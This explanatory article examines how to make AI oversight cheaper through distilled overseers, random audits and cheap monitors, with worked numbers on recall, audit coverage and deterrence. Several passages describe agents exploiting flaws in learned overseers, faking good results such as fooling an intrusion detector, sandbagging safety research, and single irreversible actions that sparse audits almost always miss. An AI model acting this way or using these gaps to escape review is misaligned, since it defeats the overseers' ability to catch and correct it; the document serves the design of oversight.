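# Making AI oversight cheaper: distilled overseers, random audits and cheap monitors

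## What careful oversight costs and three ways to spend less

Oversight of an AI system means checking what it writes or does and acting on the result. During training, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have people rate the model's answers and adjust the model towards answers that score well. After release, reviewers and automatic filters look for harmful behaviour so that someone can stop it. Both kinds of checking require telling good work from bad, which gets harder as models write longer programs and work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

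In amplified oversight, a person judges an AI's behaviour with AI assistance, so that the judgement is better than the same person would reach alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, aims for feedback on a single output as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind that output and could reflect on the decision without limit. The more common name is "scalable oversight". *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains that the newer term exists because the older one can also mean spreading oversight across many inputs. Improving each judgement conflicts with covering more inputs, because most ways of improving a judgement make it slower, so the same money buys fewer judgements.

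### How assistance helps a judge, and what it adds to the bill

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. In a method called critique, a second AI trained to find flaws can point to a few lines, so the lawyer only has to decide whether those lines really are a flaw. Critique works at least some of the time. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, raters with AI critiques caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without them. But the developer has to train the critic and run it on every output, and the person has to read the criticism, which may be wrong, as well as the work.

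Debate deals with wrong criticism by adding a critic of the critic. Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, each pointing out flaws in the other's output. The tree of possible arguments is far too large to read, so the judge follows only one line through it. The hope is that a debater who lies anywhere in the tree will lose, because the opponent can steer the debate to the lie. This works only if lying undetected is harder than refuting a lie, which is still being researched. Each judgement now requires several turns of model output and a judge with enough patience and attention, both limited, to weigh the opposing arguments.

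Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. In iterated amplification, the best-known version, answers to easy subquestions are combined into answers to harder questions, which are then used to train a model for even harder ones. At first, a human has to combine the answers. The work grows quickly. If a question is split into four parts, and each part into four more, there are sixteen small questions to answer and five sets of answers to combine.

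Jain and colleagues had 475 people check single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model, for factual accuracy. Without AI help, the raters checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, but at that pace it takes about 13 minutes of labour per sentence. An AI fact-checker, sampled 50 times per sentence, was right 87.7% of the time on its own. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when people took over the sentences on which the AI was least confident and saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Checking a long program or a day's work by an agent would take far longer than checking single sentences.

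Assistance can also make people less accurate where oversight matters most, on the items the AI gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items unaided, 61.7% when an AI offered candidate answers, and 64.5% when an AI split the task and filled in most of the parts. On items that the AI itself got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22% with either kind of help. The raters were crowd workers and the comparison is observational, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained reviewers. Below, "careful review" means a full check by a person with AI assistance, and it is the standard against which every cheaper check is compared. Careful review has errors of its own, since having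 an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### A budget for each action

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on AIs so capable that their actions have properties no human could understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that a more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions. People could understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough, but they don't have time to do that for all of them. A project therefore has to limit the effort spent on each action, for example to a set number of minutes of skilled labour, and that limit determines how subtle a harmful action has to be for reviewers to miss it. On this view, AI assistance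 helps reviewers make better judgements in the same amount of time.

A reply under the post gives an example from software. Someone tells an agent to fix a bug, and the agent writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and work out whether it adds a security hole, which takes some understanding of the surrounding code, the tests and the purpose of the change. The reviewer only needs to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be. A competent engineer could probably do this with a free day, but perhaps not in five minutes.

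Much depends on which systems become dangerous first. Shlegeris expects a lot of the risk to come from early models that are not much smarter than people, and finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the project spent its whole budget examining it. He grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions there is no difference between "too expensive" and "impossible". Shah and colleagues add that some outputs may rest on statistical patterns in large datasets, or on concepts with no short description in words, and it is doubtful that longer explanations would help with these. The quantitative view therefore fits code review much better than it fits some other work.

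The budget may not have to be tiny. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn more from each label (his word for one verdict of the oversight process), developers may train them best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use now. He raises this as a research question and has no measurements to settle it.

The example used from here on has invented numbers. Suppose that a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, that 100 of these are harmful, and that a careful review of each action takes 10 minutes. Reviewing everything would take about 167,000 hours a day, or some 20,800 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Even if they never made a mistake, the reviewers would spend about 1,670 hours for each harmful action they found.

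Careful oversight is slow as well as expensive. Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, how many reviews a given budget buys in a given time, from latency, how long one review takes to arrive. Hiring more people raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency. Even with all 20,800 reviewers working, reviewing any one action takes at least ten minutes, and an agent that acts every five seconds could take 120 steps in that time. The company can make the agent wait, which makes it much less useful, or let it continue and review the action afterwards. Slow reviews also delay training labels, so a model that learns continuously from its latest outputs learns less well.

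### The alignment tax

Reviewers' wages and agents' waiting time are part of what writers on AI safety call the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, where "aligned" means roughly that the system does what its developers intend. The cost may be money, delay or lost performance. According to markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax alignment removes all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Some technical work uses the term more narrowly. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses it to mean the capability that a model loses when training brings it to a fixed safety target. This section uses the broader sense.

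The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax and making it smaller. Cheaper oversight does the second, and competition is the main reason to want it. A developer that reviews everything will release later and charge more than a rival that does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race between the United States and China, argues that the racers rationally minimise the tax, but its evidence, such as laboratories closing safety teams, is thin. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the milder claim that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and sacrifices little capability.

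Recent events also suggest that a developer will struggle to keep up an expensive precaution alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed in 2023 to halting work on a model that crossed certain risk thresholds. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, its revised policy no longer stops a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one. Anthropic also refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the department's business. Hours later, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Neither episode concerns the hours that reviewers work, but a review team of 20,800 would also be a very expensive precaution.

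### Training and deployment

Shah and colleagues expect careful oversight to be too expensive to apply to every action during training, and even more so during deployment, when the system serves real users. They would delegate much of this oversight to cheaper AI systems in both settings, but a mistake causes different damage in each.

In training, the overseer's verdicts shape the model, so if the overseer wrongly rewards some kind of answer, the model learns to produce more answers of that kind. Bad behaviour may also disappear from the scores because the model has learned to misbehave in ways the overseer cannot detect. In deployment, developers use the verdicts to block an action or start an investigation, and a mistake lets only that one action through. But a model tends to behave well in situations that were common in training, so the remaining failures are rare and happen in unfamiliar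 circumstances, where a monitor is also least likely to be reliable. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to use different techniques for monitoring than for training.

Missing a case also has different consequences in training and deployment. The model doesn't learn from an output that nobody reviews in training, but an unreviewed output in deployment may result in a deleted database.

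### Three ways to spend less

A developer can train a fast model to reproduce the judgements of the slow process. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, and the fast model is a learned overseer. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns from a limited number of human ratings and then scores every output during training. Some proposals repeat this in a loop, with the learned overseer helping people make the next round of careful judgements.

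Another option is to keep the careful review but apply it to fewer decisions. A random audit selects decisions by chance at a set rate, so the agent cannot predict which of its actions someone will examine. Auditing one decision in a hundred would cut the number of reviewers from 20,800 to about 208. The idea is familiar outside AI research. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2*, written for lawyers and compliance staff, recommends randomised sampling as a remedy for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

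Another way to spend less is to use a cheap monitor, a model or classifier that costs much less than careful review, to score every action or transcript and flag the suspicious ones for further review. Developers can arrange several checks in a cascade, where each check is more expensive than the last and is applied only to what the previous one flagged. For the cheap stage, they often want a trusted model, which is unlikely to deceive its overseers because it is too weak or is well enough understood.

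### Measuring what a check catches

Comparing these options takes some vocabulary from statistics. Suppose that a monitor scores 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, which here is 9 out of 10 (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, which is 99 out of 990 (10%). Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, which is 9 out of 108 (about 8%).

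Recall matters most when no later check will catch what the monitor misses. Low precision limits how a developer can respond to a flag. If eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, shutting down the agent on every flag would be absurd, and even reviewing each one carefully may cost too much.

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common harmful actions are. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would flag 90 harmful and 90 harmless actions, and its precision would be 50%. In the running example, only one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of just 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

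## Theory: training a fast model to imitate a slow overseer

Iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's version of decomposition, alternates between two steps. In amplification, the slow step, a person and several copies of a model work out an answer. In distillation, the developer trains a new model to give that answer directly.

### How the loop works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert, H, who answers questions with help from copies of a model, X. H receives a question and poses subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number. A copy of X answers each subquestion, and H combines the results into an answer to the original question. X trains on the original question and the final answer, without the steps in between, and may reach the answer by a completely different route from H's.

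At first the model X gives random answers, so the human H ignores them and answers only the questions a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split somewhat harder questions into pieces that X can handle, X learns the harder answers, and the process repeats. This works as long as H with several copies of X does at least slightly better than one copy alone. The collaboration can be inefficient, because any improvement gives X something to learn.

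*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's guest post about the scheme, compares it with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network many times to look ahead and pick a better move, and the network then learns to predict the search's choice. The rules of Go determine who won, but Christiano's scheme is meant for questions with no such outside measure, where the only standard for a good answer lies in how H chooses and combines the pieces.

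OpenAI gives the example of defending a computer network that is too large for one person to assess. Someone could ask one copy of the model to consider attacks on the servers and another to consider attacks on the routers, and then ask how the two kinds of attack might interact. For an overseer, the question would be whether an action is harmful. Someone reviewing a code change might ask one copy of the current overseer which parts of the program the change affects, and another whether user input can now reach the database unchecked. The next overseer would learn to give the reviewer's verdict directly from the code.

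This takes a lot of the expert's time, so Christiano and his co-authors trained another model, H′, to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. They then used H′ in place of H to produce training data for X. They had to keep updating H′ because the answers it combines change as X improves.

### What the developer saves

Suppose that a question splits into ten subquestions, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Answering it in full takes 1,000 calls to the model at the bottom level, and a person or model has to split a question and combine the answers 111 times above that. A distilled model that has learned the answer needs one call. In training, each generation does a single level of splitting, with ten calls to the previous generation's model. Three generations can therefore approximate the 1,000-call tree without anyone running it in full,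 using only ten calls per training answer.

Christiano and colleagues measured how much computation and expert input training required on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points. Producing each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′. Because they used each answer about ten times before discarding it, the method needed only about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers. The expert, H, supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

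A hand-written algorithm stood in for H in these tests, so the results show only that the loop can be stable and fairly efficient when a good way of splitting the question exists. They are not evidence that people can split messy real questions, or that a model could learn how people do it. The 2018 paper states both limits explicitly and says realistic tasks are expected to need much more data.

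The best argument for distillation is that the developer pays for an expensive judgement once, in training, and reuses it on every later decision. Suppose the company with 1,000,000 agent actions a day collects 50,000 careful reviews to train a learned overseer. At 10 minutes each, the reviews take about 8,300 hours, or 5% of the time needed to review a single day's actions in full. Spread over the first year's actions, that is less than a tenth of a second of reviewer time per action. The learned overseer can also answer before the agent takes its next step. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* predicts that the finished model will cost about as much to run as any other learned model, but leaves open how much training will cost.

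### Small overseers trained for one job

A distilled overseer can only be as good as the judgements it learns from. Some researchers now argue for training a small, specialised overseer on automatically checked results instead, so that a human teacher's accuracy doesn't limit its own.

They start from the fact that many oversight problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take a long search, but confirming that the resulting code contains malware is much easier. A developer can therefore generate huge numbers of attempts, score them automatically and train a model on the scores. Data is plentiful because AI systems produce transcripts and internal activations whenever they run. If general ability isn't what makes a good overseer, developers can improve oversight without waiting for better general models, and groups without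 the money to build those models can contribute.

Some evidence for this comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, a small open model, to describe which inputs activate a given neuron, and its descriptions scored higher than those of GPT-4, a much larger general model. They scored each description by having another language model use it to predict the neuron's activity, then comparing the prediction with the real activity. Some descriptions may therefore suit that model better than they suit a human reader.

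However, describing neurons is very different from spotting one harmful action among 10,000. The argument is also weakest for behaviour that nobody can easily check, such as a cheat subtle enough to fool expert programmers, or an agent deliberately doing poor work on safety research. And a specialised overseer that grades well today may grade badly once developers train a more capable agent against it. Using the overseer only to inspect finished models reduces that risk, but then it provides no training signal, which was much of its appeal.

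### Average agreement and rare cases

The rate of agreement with the original, which is the usual test of an imitator, is a poor test of an overseer. In the running example, 100 of the day's 1,000,000 actions are harmful. The table compares a model that approves everything with one that catches 90% of the harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 1%, with careful review taken as correct.

| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Agreement with careful review |
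|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Catches 90%, with 1% false positives | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 99.00% |

The useless overseer scores higher on agreement, so a company that used agreement to choose between the two would choose the wrong one. Training that rewards agreement also favors the useless overseer.

The fast model also has few harmful actions to learn from. If the company picks its 50,000 training actions at random, it should expect about five to be harmful. It can weight each missed harmful action as heavily as 10,000 false alarms, so that a model that approves everything no longer scores well. But five examples can't cover deleted databases, leaked passwords, hidden security holes and whatever else an agent might do. The model has to extrapolate, and its agreement with the slow overseer on ordinary actions doesn't show how well it will do so.

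*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can miss a sufficiently rare failure even when deployment is identical to training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raises the same concern about agents, which may perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input in deployment. A learned overseer that was never trained on such an input may well approve the agent's behavior on it.

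### How errors compound

For the method to succeed, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires distillation to produce a faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Real distillation falls short of this. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was imitating. That combination did slightly worse on each level of questions than X did on the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one harder question right.

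Small losses like these add up over many generations. If each new overseer reproduces 99% of the previous one's correct judgements, and errors are independent and never corrected, about 90% of the judgements (0.99¹⁰) are still right after ten generations. Errors also add up within a single answer. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calculates that if ten combined decisions each have a 1% chance of failing, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails. At that rate, the chance that every call is right in the tree with 1,000 bottom-level calls is about 1 in 23,000. The tree's answer can only be reliable if the people or models higher up notice bad subanswers and discard them.

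Christiano has proposed a remedy borrowed from fault-tolerant computing, in which three copies of the model discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two fail about 0.03% of the time. If the good copies always win the vote in the remaining cases, about 99.7% of the judgements would still be right after ten generations, compared with 90% using one copy. This requires at least three times as many calls, plus time for each copy to take part in the discussion. Voting is also harder on open-ended questions, because three good copies may each give a different good answer and fail to recognise that the other answers are good.

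The remedy depends on independent errors, but copies of a model that share the same weights and training data will tend to fail on the same inputs, and then all three vote for the mistake. Correlated errors don't necessarily accumulate, however. If every generation fails on the same 1% of actions, agreement with the original judgements stays at 99% however many generations there are. But the overseer then gets those actions wrong in every generation, and in the running example 1% of a day's actions is 10,000, enough to include all 100 harmful ones. The 90% figure is therefore too low for average agreement and may be far too high for agreement on the harmful actions.

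A developer can also bring the expert back between generations to correct errors, but each correction takes some of the expert's time, which H′ was meant to save.

### Errors under optimisation

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer's errors are accidental. When a developer trains an agent to score well with a learned overseer, training searches for high-scoring outputs, and it finds outputs the overseer overrates as readily as outputs that deserve their scores.

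Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a bad one that the overseer mistakenly gives a perfect score, higher than any honest answer gets. An agent that ignores the score will rarely produce such an answer. But if the agent produces 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is about 10%. With 10,000 answers, it is more than 99.99%. The overseer is still as accurate on a random answer, but it is almost useless for choosing the best one. Training adjusts the model over many steps instead of picking from a batch, so these figures are only an illustration, but it also favours answers that the overseer wrongly scores highly. Experimenters have measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in real reward models.

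An agent can exploit a flaw in its overseer without intending to deceive anyone. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, the agent may learn a line of thought that has nothing to do with the overseer but happens to trigger the flaw. One hope is that training changes the agent gradually, so that an overseer built from a slightly earlier version could spot an exploit while it is still developing. Critics reply that the training process may use far more computation than the overseer and will eventually find its flaws. They add that ruling out one class of exploit gives little assurance about the others.

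How much of this applies depends on how the distilled model is used. A commenter under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers the loop safe if each new model only imitates the amplified expert, but unsafe if it seeks the expert's approval. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function and train an agent to maximise it. Developers now use reward models this way. An overseer avoids most of this pressure if it only monitors a deployed agent and its scores are never used in training.

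### When the agent changes

Labels for a learned overseer also go out of date. Developers can label a set of images once and train many models on it, because the labels stay correct. Christiano's *Efficient feedback* explains why this fails for an agent that acts or answers questions. As the agent learns, it gives new answers that reviewers haven't rated. It also changes its surroundings. For example, users respond to its mistakes with clarifying questions and detailed corrections that rarely occur in ordinary conversation, so the original data don't cover these exchanges.

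An overseer trained on last year's coding agent has learned that agent's faults. If the company then gives its agents access to a payment system, none of the 50,000 careful reviews will cover payments. The overseer will still score these actions, and nobody can tell from a score alone that it has no basis. To keep using the fast overseer, the company therefore has to keep paying for new careful reviews, and it needs more of them the faster its agents change.

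### Can a carefully overseen agent stay competitive?

Distillation is meant to lower the alignment tax. Commenters on Christiano's proposals objected that his overseer would cost more to run than the reward functions other developers use, so agents trained with it would fall behind.

Christiano answered that the overseer's cost matters only in proportion to how often the developer uses it. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, the developer should consult it on fewer than one action in ten. If the agent costs 1 unit per action, scoring every action brings the average total to 11 units per action, scoring one in ten brings it to 2, and scoring one in a hundred brings it to 1.1. The agent would learn from the few scored actions and the many unscored ones, an approach called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small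 loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward.

The commenters doubted that a few scores would be enough. One worried that they contain too little information to determine what the overseer wants. Another suggested that an agent might perform worse with a complicated overseer than with a simple reward, even if the developer had the same budget. An agent with a simple reward, such as winning a game, can build an accurate internal model of that reward and use it to compare many possible actions. With a complicated overseer, the agent would have only a rough model and each comparison would take more computation, so it could consider fewer options.

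The same commenter asked why rewards were needed at all if the amplified overseer could already demonstrate the right behaviour for the agent to copy. Christiano replied that he didn't see how an agent trained only by imitation could compete, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. But reinforcement learning can produce an agent that knows things its overseer doesn't. If the overseer rewards only the actions whose benefits it can foresee, the agent's extra knowledge goes unused and a less careful rival outperforms it. If the overseer instead rewards actions because their results look good, the agent may learn to fake good results. For example, an agent that defends a network could earn its reward by fooling the intrusion detector. Christiano's proposed solution is an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, but he acknowledged that how to guarantee this is far from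 obvious.

His arithmetic is right about the resources needed for scoring, but it doesn't show how much an agent can learn from sparse scores. Both sides argued that question from intuition. A learned overseer is a practical compromise because it can score the actions that the slow overseer skips. The agent then gets frequent feedback without running the slow overseer on every action, but most of that feedback comes from an imitation and has all the weaknesses of one.

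### Repairs and their price

The most direct fix is to keep collecting careful reviews of the current agent's actions. *Efficient feedback* suggests training the evaluator and the agent in parallel, so that the evaluator learns to predict people's ratings of the agent's current answers. It also suggests having people compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, because comparisons stay usable as the agent improves, while a score that once meant "excellent" has to be adjusted. Fresh labels handle drift well and can expose an exploit that the agent has begun to use often, but they do little for rare harms. At 1,000 careful reviews a day, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers and would find a harmful action, on average, once every ten days.

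Reviews are more useful when the cases are chosen by active learning, in which people label the examples likely to improve the model most, often those where it is least certain. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train five overseers separately and look for actions on which they disagree, though running five costs five times as much as running one. If they disagree on 1% of actions and the company reviews all of those carefully, it needs about 208 reviewers, as many as for auditing one action in a hundred. This method misses cases where all five overseers are confident and wrong, which are likely if they were trained on the same incomplete data.

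Developers can also use adversarial training, in which someone searches for inputs that a model gets wrong and the developer adds them to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a text classifier. People first attacked it unaided, then the team automatically paraphrased the successful attacks, and then people rewrote texts with the help of a software tool. The team trained the classifier on the resulting examples. For the company in the running example, a few thousand invented harmful actions would be a great improvement on five real ones. But someone skilled has to invent them, and careful reviewers have to confirm that they are harmful. The company must also recheck the false-positive rate, because a classifier trained on an unrealistic number of harmful actions may flag too many harmless ones.

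The search can't find every failure either. In a hypothetical example from Christiano, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th takes more than a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Real failures may not follow that formula, but any search that gets harder as it proceeds will stop before finding them all. A deployed system then has far more opportunities to run into the remaining failures than its developers had to find them. Searchers also tend to find the kinds of failure they can imagine. Random audits don't have that bias, but reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless actions.

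## Theory: what random audits can measure and deter

A company can use random audits to estimate how often its agents misbehave, to catch particular harmful actions, or to discourage misbehaviour. How much it needs to review depends heavily on the purpose. Auditing 1% of actions gives a usable estimate within weeks but catches very few harmful actions. It discourages misbehaviour only under conditions that a trained model may not meet.

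### Estimating the failure rate

If reviewers check n randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, some of the unchecked actions may still be harmful. When a share p of all actions is harmful, the chance that n reviews find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on p, and call this the rule of three. If p were any higher, a clean audit would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

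In the running example, a 1% audit means 10,000 reviews a day. If all of them are clean, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 3 in 10,000, so there could still be up to about 300 harmful actions a day. The true number is 100, and at that rate the audit would be clean on 37% of days. The limit on the rate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of actions. A company with ten times as many actions could establish the same limit with 10,000 reviews, but it would mean up to ten times as many harmful actions.

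If the reviewers find one harmful action in a day, the best estimate is 100 a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 560. At that rate, after 30 days they will have done 300,000 reviews and found about 30 harmful actions, which narrows the interval to between 67 and 143 a day. To show that fewer than one action in a million is harmful, the company needs 3,000,000 reviews that find no harmful actions, which would take 300 days. By then it will probably have retrained or replaced its agents, and the earlier reviews are poor evidence about the new ones.

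Reviewers' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they miss one harmful action in five, the limit after a day with no reported cases rises from 300 to 375. False alarms distort the estimate more. If reviewers wrongly report one harmless action in 1,000, they will report about ten false cases a day along with the one real case, and the company will estimate 1,100 harmful actions a day instead of 100. A second, independent review of each reported case would remove most of these errors and add only about eleven reviews a day.

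The arithmetic assumes the company draws single actions. Reviewers may need to read a whole session to understand one action, so the company might draw sessions instead. If each session contains 100 actions, an audit of 10,000 actions covers only 100 sessions, so n in the rule of three is 100. A clean audit would show only that fewer than 3% of sessions contain something harmful. If all 100 of the day's harmful actions happened in one session, the audit would have a 1% chance of including it.

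*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that an audit gives an unbiased estimate of an adaptive agent's violation rate only if the agent cannot tell before acting whether it will be audited.

### Catching particular actions

The same 1% audit finds, on average, one of the day's 100 harmful actions. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If an agent takes a single disastrous action, such as deleting a customer database, there is a 99% chance that no reviewer will look at it.

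The odds of catching an agent improve slowly as it repeats harmful actions. The chance of missing all n of them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 actions. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 300 harmful actions in 25 minutes, before reviewers had finished their first few cases. Many of the company's agents probably run on the same model, which helps reviewers because they can find a fault common to all the copies in any of them. If the copies together take 100 harmful actions a day, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding an example within three days.

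| Share of actions audited | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions a day still possible after one clean day | Chance of finding at least one of 100 | Chance of catching one particular action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 | about 3,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 208 | about 300 | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 2,083 | about 30 | over 99.9% | 10% |

To have a 95% chance of catching one particular action, the company would have to audit 95% of all actions, which saves almost nothing. Random audits can therefore find recurring faults that the company can tolerate a few hundred times, but they are nearly useless against a rare act that does irreversible harm.

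### The price of misbehaving

An audit could also prevent harm that no reviewer sees, if an agent stands to lose something when it is caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. In the simplest version, an offence with a gain of 1 stops being worthwhile at a 1% audit rate once the penalty exceeds 100, and at a 0.1% rate once it exceeds 1,000. By this reasoning, a company could save almost all of its reviewers' time by making penalties ten or a hundred times larger.

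*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies people, such as loan applicants, who can fake the information that a scoring system uses. In the basic model, audits deter a given kind of faking exactly when the probability of detection, multiplied by what the faker stands to lose, is at least as large as the gain. The loss includes the loan and any penalty.

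In their example, an applicant who falls just short of approval can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating assets, which costs 0.2. Getting caught costs another 2. If the lender checks 5% of asset claims, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the cost of the credential, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40%, lying costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same when the lender checks 20% of claims, and checking more than that costs the lender money without deterring this applicant further.

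Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap penalties, because otherwise the lender could audit almost nobody and threaten the few it catches with enormous losses. Audits sometimes accuse honest people, and a huge penalty makes each false accusation more harmful. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers milder penalties and more checks. Welfare is highest when the audits are just strong enough to deter.

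The same reasoning suggests different audit rates for different kinds of action. Suppose that 20,000 of the company's 1,000,000 daily actions are payments, and that the gain from misusing a payment is so large that only a 20% audit rate would deter it. A uniform 1% audit covers only 200 payments. The company could instead review 4,000 payments chosen at random and spread the remaining 6,000 reviews at random over everything else, which lowers the rate there to about 0.6%. By the rule of three, a day whose audits found no harm could then still include up to about 15 harmful payments, down from 300, and up to about 490 other harmful actions, up from 300.

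Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that finding such allocations becomes computationally intractable when people can cheat through overlapping sets of features and the number of inspections has a hard limit. An agent that can do the same damage through email, a shared folder or a database seems to create this kind of overlap. The model also assumes that the lender announces its audit policy in advance and keeps to it.

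### Why successful deterrence weakens auditing

Without such a commitment, the auditor decides whether a check is worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game between a solver, an AI that produces answers, and an auditor, a second AI that decides whether to send an answer for an expensive check. The solver earns a higher reward if its answer passes the check or goes unchecked, and a lower one if the answer fails. The solver also gains something extra from misbehaving, for example because earlier training rewarded persuasive but wrong answers.

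Call the extra gain Ω, the reward for passing r_A and the reward for failing r_M. With an audit probability of p, the solver expects r_A if it behaves well and Ω + (1 − p)r_A + p·r_M if it misbehaves. Setting the two equal gives

p = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The solver is indifferent between behaving well and misbehaving at a critical audit rate, which equals its gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between what it earns for passing and for failing. Suppose passing earns 1, failing earns −9 and misbehaving adds 0.1. The gap is 10, so the critical rate is 1%. At a 2% audit rate, misbehaving earns 0.90 on average, compared with 1 for behaving well. At 0.5%, it earns 1.05. If the gain from misbehaving rises to 0.5, the critical rate rises to 5%.

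The auditor has a similar calculation. It earns a reward for catching a bad answer, loses a fixed amount for every audit, and takes an extra penalty if the answer turns out to be good. If a catch is worth 99 and the fixed loss and the penalty are 1 each, auditing has a positive expected reward only when more than 2% of answers are bad. Below that rate, the auditor does better by not auditing, but then the solver gains by misbehaving again, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

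Under the usual conditions, the game's only equilibrium has the solver misbehaving 2% of the time and the auditor checking 1% of the time. The 2% depends only on the auditor's payoffs, so changing the solver's penalty doesn't affect it. If the company roughly doubles the gap between the solver's payoffs for passing and failing, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 0.5% and the share of bad answers stays the same. To reach one bad answer in 10,000, as in the running example, a catch would have to be worth about 20,000 to the auditor if its other payoffs stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two AIs won't necessarily settle at the equilibrium, so they propose a controller that keeps adjusting both sets of rewards during training. They tested it on a small coding system.

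A company can avoid part of this problem by drawing audits automatically at a fixed rate, whatever the reviewers find, so that the 10,000 reviews take place even when agents behave well. But the reviewers also need to stay attentive, which is harder when harmful actions are rare. In the running example, each of the 208 reviewers does 48 reviews a day and sees a harmful action about once every 208 working days. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that organisations may have more difficulty motivating human overseers, and pay more to do it, as AI becomes more reliable. The company could plant known harmful actions among the cases, which would give reviewers something to find and measure how many they miss. One planted case per reviewer per day would take up about 2% of their time.

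### Random review of answers that nobody flagged

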